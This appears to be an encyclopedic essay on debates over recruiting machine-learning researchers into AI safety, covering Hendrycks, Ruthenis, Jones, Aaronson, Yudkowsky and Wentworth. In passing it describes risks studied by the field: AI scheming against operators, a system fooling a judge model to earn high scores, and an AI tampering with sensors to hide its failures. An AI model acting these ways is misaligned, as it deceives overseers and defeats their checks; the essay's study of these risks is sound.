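# Recruiting machine-learning researchers into AI safety, and how the field's view of advanced AI risk changed

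## The two communities and what "recruiting" can mean

Machine learning (ML) is the part of computer science in which programs learn skills from data instead of following rules written by people. Almost everything now sold as artificial intelligence (AI) comes from it. Since about 2000, a much smaller group of people has argued that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. For most of that time, few ML researchers paid them much attention, and the group has never agreed on how to respond. Some want to recruit as many ordinary researchers and engineers as possible, some want to choose a handful, and some would rather pressure the field from outside.

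The AI safety community is the smaller group, made up of the researchers, organisations, funders and writers who work mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Mainstream ML researchers are the people outside that community who do or apply ML research, including engineers. People in the two groups often work for the same employer, since the companies that build the strongest models also fund a lot of safety research.

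The safety community fears existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) retells the stock example, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone asks a machine far cleverer than any person to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine can make more by turning the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory, and it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to interfere. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. In Burden's example of a failure, a system told to find a cure for cancer starts experimenting on people by force, which follows the instruction but isn't what the person giving it wanted.

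"AI safety" is hard to define. The simplest definition covers any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field first focused on alignment and later widened, under criticism, to subjects such as technical AI governance. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and counted as safety only work on aligning highly capable systems, interpreting them, or securing them against misuse or loss of control. Silva put papers on the robustness of narrower or already deployed models in a separate class. On that definition, the safety share of papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and a looser definition would have made both figures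 higher.

### Where the safety community came from, and why it grew apart

The AI safety community began largely outside ML departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, hoping to build a benevolent superintelligence. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later turned to the dangers of superintelligence. Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2005, and Yudkowsky started the web forum LessWrong in 2009. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject press coverage and probably money. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, started a research centre at Berkeley.

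The AI safety community now includes safety teams inside the AI companies, non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and its own funders, training programmes and forums. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes the ties between these groups, one of which is Transformer's main funder. Much of the community's money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct effort where it will do the most good. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. The community is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or couples.

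*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats all this as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and begins with an invented example of how someone joins it. A computer science undergraduate worried about the ethics of her future work joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in her spare time. The example is relevant to the argument over recruiting because she ends up belonging to the community in spirit while her job is to make AI more capable.

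Differences in method helped keep the two groups apart. Early safety writers used decision theory and probability to reason about idealised agents that maximise expected value, because the systems they worried about did not exist and could not be tested, whereas ML researchers worked by running experiments. The subject's bad reputation also kept the groups apart. Earlier promises of human-level AI had failed and research funding had then dried up, so serious people avoided talking about it. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics were as suspicious of the safety community as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

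The safety community published little where ML researchers would read it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write ML papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Many posted instead on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where even people who work on alignment professionally must win the trust of existing members before they can join. Posting is quick, and people who expect human-level AI within a few years value speed highly, but outsiders seldom test work published this way. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers from the safety side keep rediscovering methods the field already has.

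The gap between the two communities has narrowed among young researchers. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

### How mainstream machine learning rewards work

Deep learning, the kind of ML behind current systems, is closer to engineering than to physics. Theory predicts little, most ideas fail, and researchers usually find out whether something works by trying it. Measurement holds the field together, and a new line of work generally starts when somebody turns a vague aim into a defined problem with a score. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did this for vision. Programs are scored by the share of pictures they identify correctly, so even groups that otherwise disagree can compare results. Most people who worked on ImageNet had no special interest in distinguishing dog breeds.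 They used it as a small, inexpensive stand-in for the general problem of learning from complicated data, and many of the techniques they found later worked on text and speech.

Machine-learning researchers publish at conferences far more than in journals. The biggest conference, NeurIPS, accepted 1,898 main-track papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, by Silva's count. Anonymous reviewers decide which papers to accept, and their decisions are not very consistent. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers had two separate committees review the same tenth of the submissions, and one committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced a figure of 77.5%. Most interested readers have already read a paper as a preprint by the time it is published.

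Prestige follows citations, which go to very few researchers. Among researchers who led at least one paper at a top conference between 2016 and 2020, the most cited 1% received 35.5% of all citations to such papers. Early success compounds because a student with one well-known paper gets a better post, which brings better collaborators and more computing power. At leading universities, the median doctoral student leads about two top-conference papers in five or six years, usually on a topic the supervisor has a grant for. Two years on a question that reviewers do not recognise is a large part of that student's career so far.

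The leading work has moved into companies. Less than a decade ago, a university could afford the handful of graphics processors needed to train a language model. By 2025, a frontier model needed more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, as Transformer reports. The average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. From about 2022, the companies also tightened control over what their staff may publish, so some of the people best placed to study the strongest systems now need approval from communications and legal staff to write about them.

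Machine-learning researchers are hard to interest in catastrophic risk because the idea that a future machine might outwit us comes with no dataset or score, so a researcher who takes it up has nothing to show a reviewer. Researchers who work on making AI more capable also have a personal reason to think the danger is slight, since otherwise they ought to feel guilty or change jobs. Members of the safety community have their own bias towards thinking that the most important research happens among people they know.

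Most of what the field produces is capabilities research, work whose main effect is to make AI systems more able. For example, researchers at Google found that cutting a picture into patches let them run language-model designs on images with a reasonable amount of computation. Safety work can also increase general AI ability as a side effect, and this gain is called a capabilities externality. Alignment researchers developed the technique of training a system on human preferences as a way to convey what people want. People compare pairs of outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they favour. But people also favour answers from a more competent system, so the training tends to make the product more useful, and it became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. Other safety work has had hardly any such effect. Methods that protect an image classifier against pictures altered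 to fool it, for example, have almost never made the classifier more accurate in general.

### Hiring, persuading, and getting methods adopted

People who argue about recruiting ML researchers often have different activities in mind, and a sound objection to one may not apply to another.

Sometimes "recruiting" means hiring. A safety organisation with an experiment to run needs people who can train models and keep the code working, and most people with those skills learned them in mainstream ML. The employer wants competent work, which an engineer can do without worrying about human extinction. Employers do complain about the work of vetting candidates. Alex Altair, who recently chose members for a small alignment team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to assess a stranger from the internet. That extra effort alone can lead an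 organisation to hire from its own circle, even when it has no objection in principle to outsiders.

Persuasion instead means convincing researchers that the risk is real, whatever job they then do. A 2018 blog post, *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, discusses an exchange reported in the *New York Times* that shows how badly this could go. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, spent three minutes telling the writer Sam Harris that current systems were too limited to justify worrying about superintelligence. He said the worry was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists and was held instead by philosophers, social scientists and writers. Success is also hard to recognise, because a researcher who is convinced may move to a safety team, argue for caution inside her company, sign an open letter, or keep doing exactly the same work and feel worse about it.

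The blog post's answer to Etzioni was to stop trying to win that argument. ML researchers already admit that they poorly understand why their best methods work, and those methods already make decisions that affect people, so researchers have reason enough to study safety problems they can test now. This is recruiting as adoption, which means getting people to use safety methods whether or not they share the fear behind them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was the most deliberate attempt at this. The paper, written by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, set out four technical problems that any ML researcher could work on: making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering what systems do, and reducing the dangers that arise once systems are in use. Hendrycks later explained that the paper was written for academics, many of whom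 would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He then went through many of the same problems again for the safety community, this time including existential risk as a motive.

Etzioni's scorn was a serious obstacle to persuasion but a minor one to adoption, because *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* avoided the dispute. The worry that newcomers will speed up AI applies most directly to hiring, since an engineer who learns to train large models on a safety project can use that skill anywhere. It also applies to adoption when the method on offer also greatly improves AI capabilities. Unlike persuasion, adoption can bring in researchers who never had the original worry, and they may keep improving a score long after it has stopped measuring anything dangerous.

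Field-building is the community's word for deliberate work to enlarge or improve a research field through courses, fellowships, grants, outreach and new venues. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. This definition covers hiring, persuasion and adoption, which is convenient for funders but doesn't help much in working out what a given programme is for.

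### Four positions and the facts they turn on

Those who want to recruit widely argue that mainstream ML researchers have the best record of solving technical problems in AI, and that safety will not be solved without a large share of them. Those who want to recruit only a few see AI safety as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has not yet agreed on its basic concepts, methods or standards of success, and they expect a crowd of newcomers to blur its aims or speed up capabilities. A third group relies on outside advocacy by people who do not do mainstream ML research or who speak mainly to the public and governments. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, for instance, criticizes a technical community for sounding the alarm before it had built a broad coalition. A fourth group rejects the project. Many of its members come from AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination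 and loss of privacy. They say that talk of extinction draws attention and influence away from people whom AI already hurts, and Silva makes this argument on behalf of Black communities in particular.

Some of this disagreement is about values, which no survey will settle, but much of it rests on four questions of fact. The first is whether ML researchers have become more concerned about advanced AI, since researchers who are already worried need organising more than persuading. The second is what changed their minds, if they have. It may have been advocates, or it may have been AI systems becoming visibly more powerful, in which case outreach has been credited with a change that would have happened anyway. The third is whether one person can persuade another through a conversation or an essay, and whether the effect lasts more than a week. The fourth is what recruits do once they join. This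 may be the most awkward question for people who run training programmes, because a thousand new graduates could leave the world less safe if most of them go on to build stronger models.

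## The case for recruiting widely from machine learning

The fullest case for recruiting widely is *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside began publishing in 2022. Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley and Woodside was an undergraduate on leave from Yale. They thought safety research was falling behind, and that neither of the usual approaches could take in many more people. The older, more mathematical work was pre-paradigmatic, so newcomers had no defined tasks and no score to measure their progress. Safety teams at the AI companies had defined tasks and ran experiments on real models, but their results often made the models more capable too, so adding thousands of people to that work could speed up AI development.

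One of the three pillars of Hendrycks and Woodside's alternative, "ML research precedents", rests mostly on the field's track record. Despite the faults of its conferences and citation counts, the ML community has built programs that colour black-and-white pictures, predict how proteins fold and beat the best human poker players. It did this by turning distant goals into scored problems like ImageNet. ML researchers are good at improving almost anything they can measure, and Hendrycks and Woodside think these researchers could improve many aspects of safety the same way.

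Recruiting large numbers of researchers is supposed to be safe if their work has "minimal capabilities externalities." Nobody can vet the motives of thousands of people, so their results have to be checked instead, and Hendrycks and Woodside want researchers to show by measurement that a method improves safety without improving general ability. Hendrycks's treatment of honesty is an example. He uses "honest" narrowly, for a system that outputs only what it holds to be true, whereas a truthful system outputs what is true, which depends partly on how much it knows. A researcher can make a system more honest without teaching it anything, while work on truthfulness usually makes it more accurate and so more capable.

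The "sociotechnical systems view" comes from the study of industrial accidents, which rarely have a single cause. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised several high-risk industries, considers safety culture the most important thing for an organisation to fix to prevent the next accident. If that holds for AI, having many researchers who treat safety as a normal part of the job would be valuable even if none of them solved alignment.

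According to Hendrycks and Woodside, many ML researchers in 2022 rolled their eyes at the word "alignment", and most of the leading ones had no sympathy for safety. Hendrycks and Woodside doubted that money would change this, because many leading researchers had already turned down the best-paid jobs to stay in universities. They thought warnings from people who had contributed little to ML would probably make things worse. They expected an interesting, well-defined problem to work better, especially if solving it brought prestige.

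A researcher can agree that a problem matters without accepting the usual argument for it. *More Is Different for AI* contrasts an "Engineering" view of ML risk with a "Philosophy" view. Both groups agree that systems with the wrong objectives are an important problem that will probably get worse. The engineers believe this because of cases like Facebook's recommender system, and the philosophers because of arguments like those in *Superintelligence*. But they make very different predictions about which risks will matter most, so an engineer may work on a version of the problem that the philosophers consider irrelevant.

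The recruiting plan in *Pragmatic AI Safety* requires very little persuasion, but it depends heavily on what recruits do later. Hendrycks and Woodside admit that recruits who don't worry about existential risk may drift away from work relevant to it. They want researchers and funders who do worry about it to maintain the field and keep its work relevant. Even the broadest recruiting plan therefore needs a committed core with enough money or standing to redirect everyone else.

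### Leaving extinction out of the paper

Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried the method in 2021 with *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, how they had tried not to put off academic readers. They avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can) because most academics would not engage with research that was only about AGI. They only implied existential risk or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead. To argue that a trained system might develop its own goals, they drew on general systems theory, which they expected more readers to find convincing.

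There are therefore two reasons to work on most of the problems in the paper. ML researchers had worked for years on adversarial robustness, which means protecting models against inputs altered to fool them. Hendrycks also cares about it because developers may use one model to judge another, and a powerful system could learn to fool the judge and earn a high score without doing what anyone wanted. Similarly, he hopes that anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike anything in the training data, will one day pick out an engineered microbe or a model that is deceiving its operators.

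Hendrycks wanted more than a third of the ML research community to work on safety problems. Silva's figure for 2025 is far lower, at 6.4% of papers, though it excludes much of the robustness work that Hendrycks would count. Hendrycks thought the problems needed thousands of researchers because systems become reliable through many small improvements, more than a few people "with the purest intentions" could make. He also told the safety community to stop sneering at people who worked on nearer-term problems, and to welcome talented researchers who had no interest in effective altruism or internet forums.

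The approach seems to work better for some problems than for others. In 2022 Hendrycks said honest AI was very easy to sell to ML researchers and expected them to take it up soon. Only a handful of people were studying how to make systems averse to gaining power, and he knew of nobody working on automated moral philosophy. He wanted that work done because people may have to settle hard questions about values quickly once AI is powerful. Both topics are hard to motivate without discussing very advanced AI. Prestige and interesting problems may therefore draw the most people to topics ML researchers would have taken up anyway.

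*From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, in Tech Policy Press, summarises a review of peer-reviewed AI safety papers published up to November 2023. The review found a large literature that had grown every year since 2016. Very few of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and the rest were about engineering challenges and cybersecurity. This is good evidence that researchers will work on safety without being motivated by fear of extinction. It doesn't show how much of their work bears on extinction, because a paper written according to Hendrycks's plan would not mention that motive.

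### A safety method that costs 10% more

In *Reshaping the AI Industry*, Ruthenis (2022) asks what would happen if alignment research succeeded. Suppose someone finds a method that solves alignment but adds 10% to the computing needed to train any model. A developer that spends $300 million on computing for one model would have to spend another $30 million, which it could have put toward a bigger model. Every developer might pay, most might ignore the method, or the leading companies might promise to use it as soon as their models look dangerous and then misjudge when that is. In either of the last two cases, a catastrophe could still happen even though a solution exists.

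Ruthenis thinks reality would probably be messier. Deep learning advances by trial and error, so the solution may be a set of fiddly fixes that need adjusting for each new kind of model. It wouldn't then be enough for a chief executive to decide to spend the $30 million, because researchers would have to apply the fixes properly every time they trained a large model, and those who think the danger is imaginary would cut corners. Ruthenis asks what would be different later if safety advocates can't persuade the field to take a little trouble now.

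The example makes a strong case that somebody has to get safety methods adopted, but it doesn't show that recruiting researchers is the way to do it. Executives control the training budget, and a government could require the method by law. Ruthenis more or less accepts this. Ruthenis is more optimistic about targeted efforts to convince industry leaders than about broad appeals, lists laws and public pressure among the options, and writes that "the goal" is "not outreach". Ruthenis wants to change what the industry rewards, and sees changing minds as one way to do that.

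Hendrycks argues that a larger safety community would make safety methods cheaper and developers more likely to use them. If a few hundred engineers cut the extra computing a method needs from 10% to 1%, a developer with a $300 million computing budget would pay an extra $3 million instead of $30 million, and would need much less convincing. Developers needed almost no convincing to train on human preferences, because it made chatbots that customers liked better.

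Ruthenis rejects the second pillar of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which is that safety research should advance capabilities as little as possible. If a capabilities researcher moves to a project that helps alignment a little and advances capabilities no faster than her old work did, Ruthenis counts it as a gain. That follows if she would otherwise have stayed in capabilities research. But if a student who might have become a doctor joins the same project, she adds capabilities work that would not otherwise have been done, which is one reason others prefer to recruit few people.

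Ruthenis also argues from numbers, using a rough estimate of 49 hours of other AI research for every hour of safety research. If the other researchers spent 2% of their time on alignment, they would add 0.98 hours for every existing hour of safety research, almost doubling the total. Using Silva's 2025 figure, and treating papers as a stand-in for hours, the same 2% would add only about 29%. Ruthenis suggests that progress might double or triple if a significant fraction of AI researchers contributed at 5% of a specialist's rate. At 49 to 1, doubling it would take about 41% of them and tripling it about 82%, so "significant" has to mean a large part of the field.

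Ruthenis cites public-opinion research which found that people who know a subject well are hard to argue out of their beliefs, and that changing how much weight they give to different considerations works better. Ruthenis also recommends "sideways" appeals, such as good pay, a less crowded field and interesting problems that need little computing power, and expects these to work on people entering machine learning but to have little effect on its stars. To keep such appeals honest, Ruthenis proposes asking whether a plan would fail if everyone knew about it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* arguably passes this test, since Hendrycks publicly explained what the paper had left unsaid.

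One reader of *Reshaping the AI Industry* objected that winning over the whole industry would only delay the danger. Computing power would keep getting cheaper, and unless researchers also solved the technical problem, someone outside the industry would eventually build a dangerous system. Ruthenis replied that the industry, once won over, would do that technical work itself.

### Engineers and people in mid-career

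While Hendrycks and Ruthenis want to change a whole field, Andy Jones mainly wanted to fill vacancies when he wrote *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021). Jones worked at Anthropic, an AI company that describes itself as focused on safety. He argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had made part of AI safety experimental. GPT-3 was probably not dangerous, but it might already have some of the faults that would make a later system dangerous, and researchers could try to fix them in GPT-3 first. Experiments on such models needed custom software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to work on such software.

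Jones said that any engineer who could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major ML library should apply. Every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining AI safety, and Jones said the company did not firmly distinguish engineers from researchers. In replies to readers, he attributed the shortage to lack of awareness, a mismatch of skills and Anthropic's very high standards. The missing skills were more in numerical computing and running programs across many machines than in ML. He estimated that someone with the right mathematics could learn the ML in a few months of full-time work.

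Many people already wanted to work on AI safety. Redwood Research had about 500 applicants for a training camp at the time and accepted 30. One commenter complained that the community called the situation an emergency but had nothing for anyone but the very best programmers to do. Recruiting more widely would not have fixed this unless somebody also paid for training or lowered the entry standards. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) widened the call to include designers, web developers, product managers and founders.

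More recent calls are also for experienced people from outside ML. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) appeared after the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, drew new attention to AI safety. It proposes headhunting mid-career people, particularly for communications, operations and management. Most training programmes suit students, and few people with an established career will quit for a three-month fellowship with no job at the end. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers looked up the most successful competitive debaters of the past decade, invited them to two days of talks on AI risk, and helped the interested ones apply for jobs. Under the proposal, participants in similar workshops could get a grant to cover a career change and an introduction to possible co-founders.

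Jones only needed engineers to have been persuaded a little beforehand. Besides the code, he asked them for a thoughtful answer to a question about AI and the future, so a good programmer who had never considered the subject would fail. The 2026 proposal relies much more on persuasion. It assumes that about a week of reading and a weekend workshop can prepare an experienced professional, and it recommends leaving the community's internal disagreements until later. One of those disagreements is whether working at an AI company reduces the danger or adds to it, and people ought to hear about this before taking a job at one. A sceptical commenter thought that hard routes into the field usefully filter for commitment, and worried that champion debaters might be persuasive enough to lead the community into the wrong strategy.

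A reader raised a similar worry about later work with Jones, citing the view that OpenAI had increased the overall risk from AI and asking why anyone should expect the work he was advertising to reduce it. His argument shows that safety experiments need good engineers, but it doesn't cover what those engineers might work on next.

### Outsiders as critics

Another reason to involve mainstream researchers is that they may notice the safety community's mistakes. A paper cited in Transformer's article on the community's insularity compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its operators, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what the animals did. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of people who already expected very powerful AI soon, and the paper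 warns that they could make the same mistake. It takes the risk of scheming seriously and calls for better evidence for that reason.

A close community can also settle on a research topic for poor reasons. Interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, grew very quickly. Hendrycks called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and certain funders. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work. That doesn't prove Hendrycks right, but reviewers with no ties to those funders might have questioned the enthusiasm earlier.

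The public would also have a reason to trust the results. A Pew Research Center survey cited by Transformer found that most American adults are confident that scientists act in the public interest. Scientists owe some of this trust to slow training and review, which safety researchers often skip. Company researchers work under different pressures. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers.

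Peer review has its own problems, though. Reviewing is hard, unpaid work, and enough reviewers have passed it to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading conference, has condemned the practice. The process is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. The experiment with two NeurIPS committees found that reviewers often disagree about which papers are good.

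Outside critics don't need to believe that advanced AI is dangerous, and a sceptic may do the job better. They should remain outsiders, though, because a critic who takes a safety job, moves in with colleagues and depends on the same few funders loses much of what made her useful. The need for outside criticism is therefore a much stronger argument for publishing at mainstream conferences and inviting strangers to criticise the work than for hiring.

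### Scott Aaronson and "Reform" alignment

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed in 2022 to spend a year working on safety for OpenAI. He had known the safety community's arguments since about 2006. He told Filan (2023), on an AI safety podcast, that he had never thought very powerful AI impossible. He had kept his distance because he saw no problem he could make progress on, and importance alone was never enough reason for him to take up a subject.

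When a reader of his blog asked what would get him to switch to AI safety, Scott Aaronson gave much the same answer. Jan Leike, the head of OpenAI's safety group, saw the exchange and wrote to say that OpenAI did have problems for him to work on. OpenAI let him stay in Texas, keep his quantum computing group and give up teaching. By then he had also seen what GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E could do. He argued that science needs either data or a clear mathematical theory so that researchers can find out when they are wrong, and that alignment had finally begun to get data.

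In *Reform AI Alignment*, a November 2022 blog post, Aaronson divided the AI safety community into two camps named after branches of Judaism. The "Orthodox" camp, around Yudkowsky, expects a few engineers to decide humanity's fate, fears a deceptive AI that suddenly turns on people, and has little interest in studying current systems. The "Reform" camp worries at least as much about people misusing AI, and sees experiments on current systems as one of the few ways to learn which safety ideas work. It also wants support from the public and mainstream science. In his slides for a 2023 talk, Aaronson summarized this approach as "start where you can make progress".

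Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, replied under the post that the Orthodox would love mainstream science to join in, but doubted that it would change fast enough. He also asked how studying DALL-E's failures could show anyone how to control an AI that might be deceiving them. Aaronson told Filan that he expects deception to develop gradually, with clumsy attempts that researchers can study before skilful ones appear. He agreed that the problem would look hopeless if deception arrived all at once. The value of recruiting people like Aaronson depends a good deal on who is right about this. On the forum LessWrong, one reader in the discussion *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment* found the framing worthwhile, while another thought the labels would only encourage tribal fighting.

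Aaronson's time at OpenAI shows how a recruit's skills can shape the work. OpenAI hoped he could adapt a result from his field in which a weak computer checks the claims of an all-powerful but untrustworthy one. It remained an analogy because the proof needs a precise mathematical statement to check, and nobody has one for an AI that cares about people. Interpretability was too experimental for his skills, but he made progress on watermarking, a way to detect text written by a language model. A program around the model adjusts its word choices so that a secret mathematical function of short word sequences is unusually high on average, and anyone with the key to that function can test for this.

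In weekly calls with Aaronson, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, would praise the watermarking and then ask how to define mathematically what it means for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson had little to report on that question. Watermarking helps against student cheating and mass-produced propaganda, which are real problems but far less serious than extinction. He thinks the two kinds of problem are connected, because people who can't stop a chatbot from giving bomb-making advice are unlikely to be able to align a superhuman AI, and because his cryptographic ideas might one day help hide an off-switch inside a model. His year is only partly encouraging for someone who wants recruits to work on the most dangerous problems, because he came for a problem that looked tractable and kept mostly to ones he could solve.

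### Recruiting every capabilities researcher

A behavioural scientist made the most extreme proposal, a "grand strategy" to move all capabilities researchers into safety until someone solves the alignment problem. The scientist compared capabilities research to burning fossil fuels and safety research to developing green energy. Advocates would talk to researchers one at a time and learn which arguments worked. Recruits would mentor newcomers, who would then mentor others, while advocates tried to make safety work more prestigious than capabilities work. The plan called for a worldwide monopoly on talented AI researchers, because any who remained in capabilities research could continue it.

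The grand strategy goes far beyond the other arguments. Hendrycks wanted a third of the field, and Jones wanted a few very good engineers. The strategy requires safety research to outpace capabilities research, but the world might need only enough safety research to solve alignment in time, and nobody knows how much that is. Conversations would also have to persuade almost everyone, including people who have heard the arguments before, and the safety community would have to find useful work for everyone who switches. Prestige would have to compete with some of the highest salaries in the world.

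One critic calculated that talking to everyone in machine learning would take hundreds of thousands to millions of hours. More than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2019, and including engineers brings the field to hundreds of thousands of people. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. The critic also feared that an organised campaign of private conversations would strike researchers as strange or unethical, and might give reckless people the idea of racing to build powerful AI.

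The same critic questioned why safety recruits should come from capabilities research at all. Suppose that each doubling of effort in a field produces about the same amount of progress, and that 49 people work in capabilities for each one in safety. Moving one person across doubles the safety effort and reduces capabilities research from 49 people to 48, a loss of only about 3% of a doubling. Almost all the benefit comes from having one more safety researcher. On those assumptions, recruiters should look for whoever would do the best safety work, wherever that person is now.

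A supporter of the plan answered that fewer than 1,000 people, most of them at a few companies and leading universities, drive the progress that matters. If so, each departure would slow capabilities research much more than the critic's calculation implies, and it would be feasible to talk to everyone in that group. There would also be little reason to try to convince the hundreds of thousands of other researchers.

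## The case for recruiting few people, chosen carefully

The critic who worked through the numbers for the grand strategy suggested that the safety community instead look for talented students who already share its concerns and can cope with a poorly defined problem. Much of the community was already doing roughly this. People who prefer to recruit this way worry that newcomers will dilute the field, that their work will speed up AI, and that clumsy outreach will backfire. They add that even if the industry were fully convinced, it would still have to solve the technical problem. Any one of these arguments could fail without the others failing, and the people who make them disagree about whom to choose.

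### Searching where the light is

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone and ends with an attack on the safety field. Yudkowsky wrote that almost everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success. Someone who can get funding that way has little reason to try something harder and probably fail. He thought another billion dollars would "produce mostly noise", because the field had no way to recognise real progress.

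Yudkowsky also expected little from brilliant outsiders. He argued that people who made their names in a field with quick, clear feedback may be unable to work without it, and may have chosen that field because success there is easy to see. Paying them $5 million each would not produce great alignment work, because they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties are. He conceded that very able people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading have better odds than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties. But his test for a core alignment researcher was whether someone could have written his list without being prompted, and he thought nobody else had shown that they could. He did not object to a large field, and in the worlds he imagined surviving, half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead.

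One reader thought Yudkowsky's claim to have worked everything out unprompted conflicted with his autobiographical essays. Yudkowsky had wanted to build a superintelligence before he came to fear one. If he could change his mind, a recruit who needs to hear an argument first may not be hopeless.

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, gives a fuller account of how dilution happens. He begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He then imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate,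 in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. If this happens across a field, most of the people left in it are working on whatever was easy, whether or not it matters.

Wentworth thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. In his example, a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first, and also needs a safety strategy, consults two experts. One thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other's view could be read, with some stretching, as allowing racing. The company adopts the second view, in a version even more favorable to racing than the expert's own.

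Wentworth also thinks individual researchers flinch from hard problems. His third researcher, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide its failures. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier. She justifies the switch afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier version is useful progress, or that it will help align near-term systems which can then tackle the rest.

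A reader of *Reshaping the AI Industry* described the same pressure in universities. Doctoral students who haven't contributed to a top conference paper by their second or third year may be called in for a talk about their future, so students want topics they can take from nothing to a paper in under a year. The reader concluded that safety needs more topics like that to become popular. Wentworth would probably see a large supply of them as part of the problem.

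Wentworth puts most of the blame on effective altruist student clubs, which makes him an awkward ally for the critic of the grand strategy. He says the clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, but the hard problems need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He doesn't insist on a physics doctorate, since he has only an undergraduate degree, but he says a doctorate in machine learning no longer shows comparable general skill. He has tried training people and now thinks nothing replaces years of technical study. He would recruit physicists and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

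Wentworth's evidence is largely his impression of people he has met, including those at ILIAD, a theory conference where he thought many attendees could see ways to start on the hard problems. One of the conference's organisers was flattered but called blanket dismissals of other work silly, and named debate, Bob's subject, as vitally important. A later reviewer on LessWrong said Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, including the technical backgrounds of participants in the MATS training programme. The reviewer also thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. A more favourable reviewer found the account of recruiting insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity.

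Another commenter doubted that Wentworth could talk able researchers out of their projects, as he should be able to if the projects were plainly doomed. Under Wentworth's theory, a researcher who loses one rationalisation will find another, which makes the theory very hard to test. The story of Alice and Bob is easier to defend, because it assumes only that funders can see output more easily than they can judge its value.

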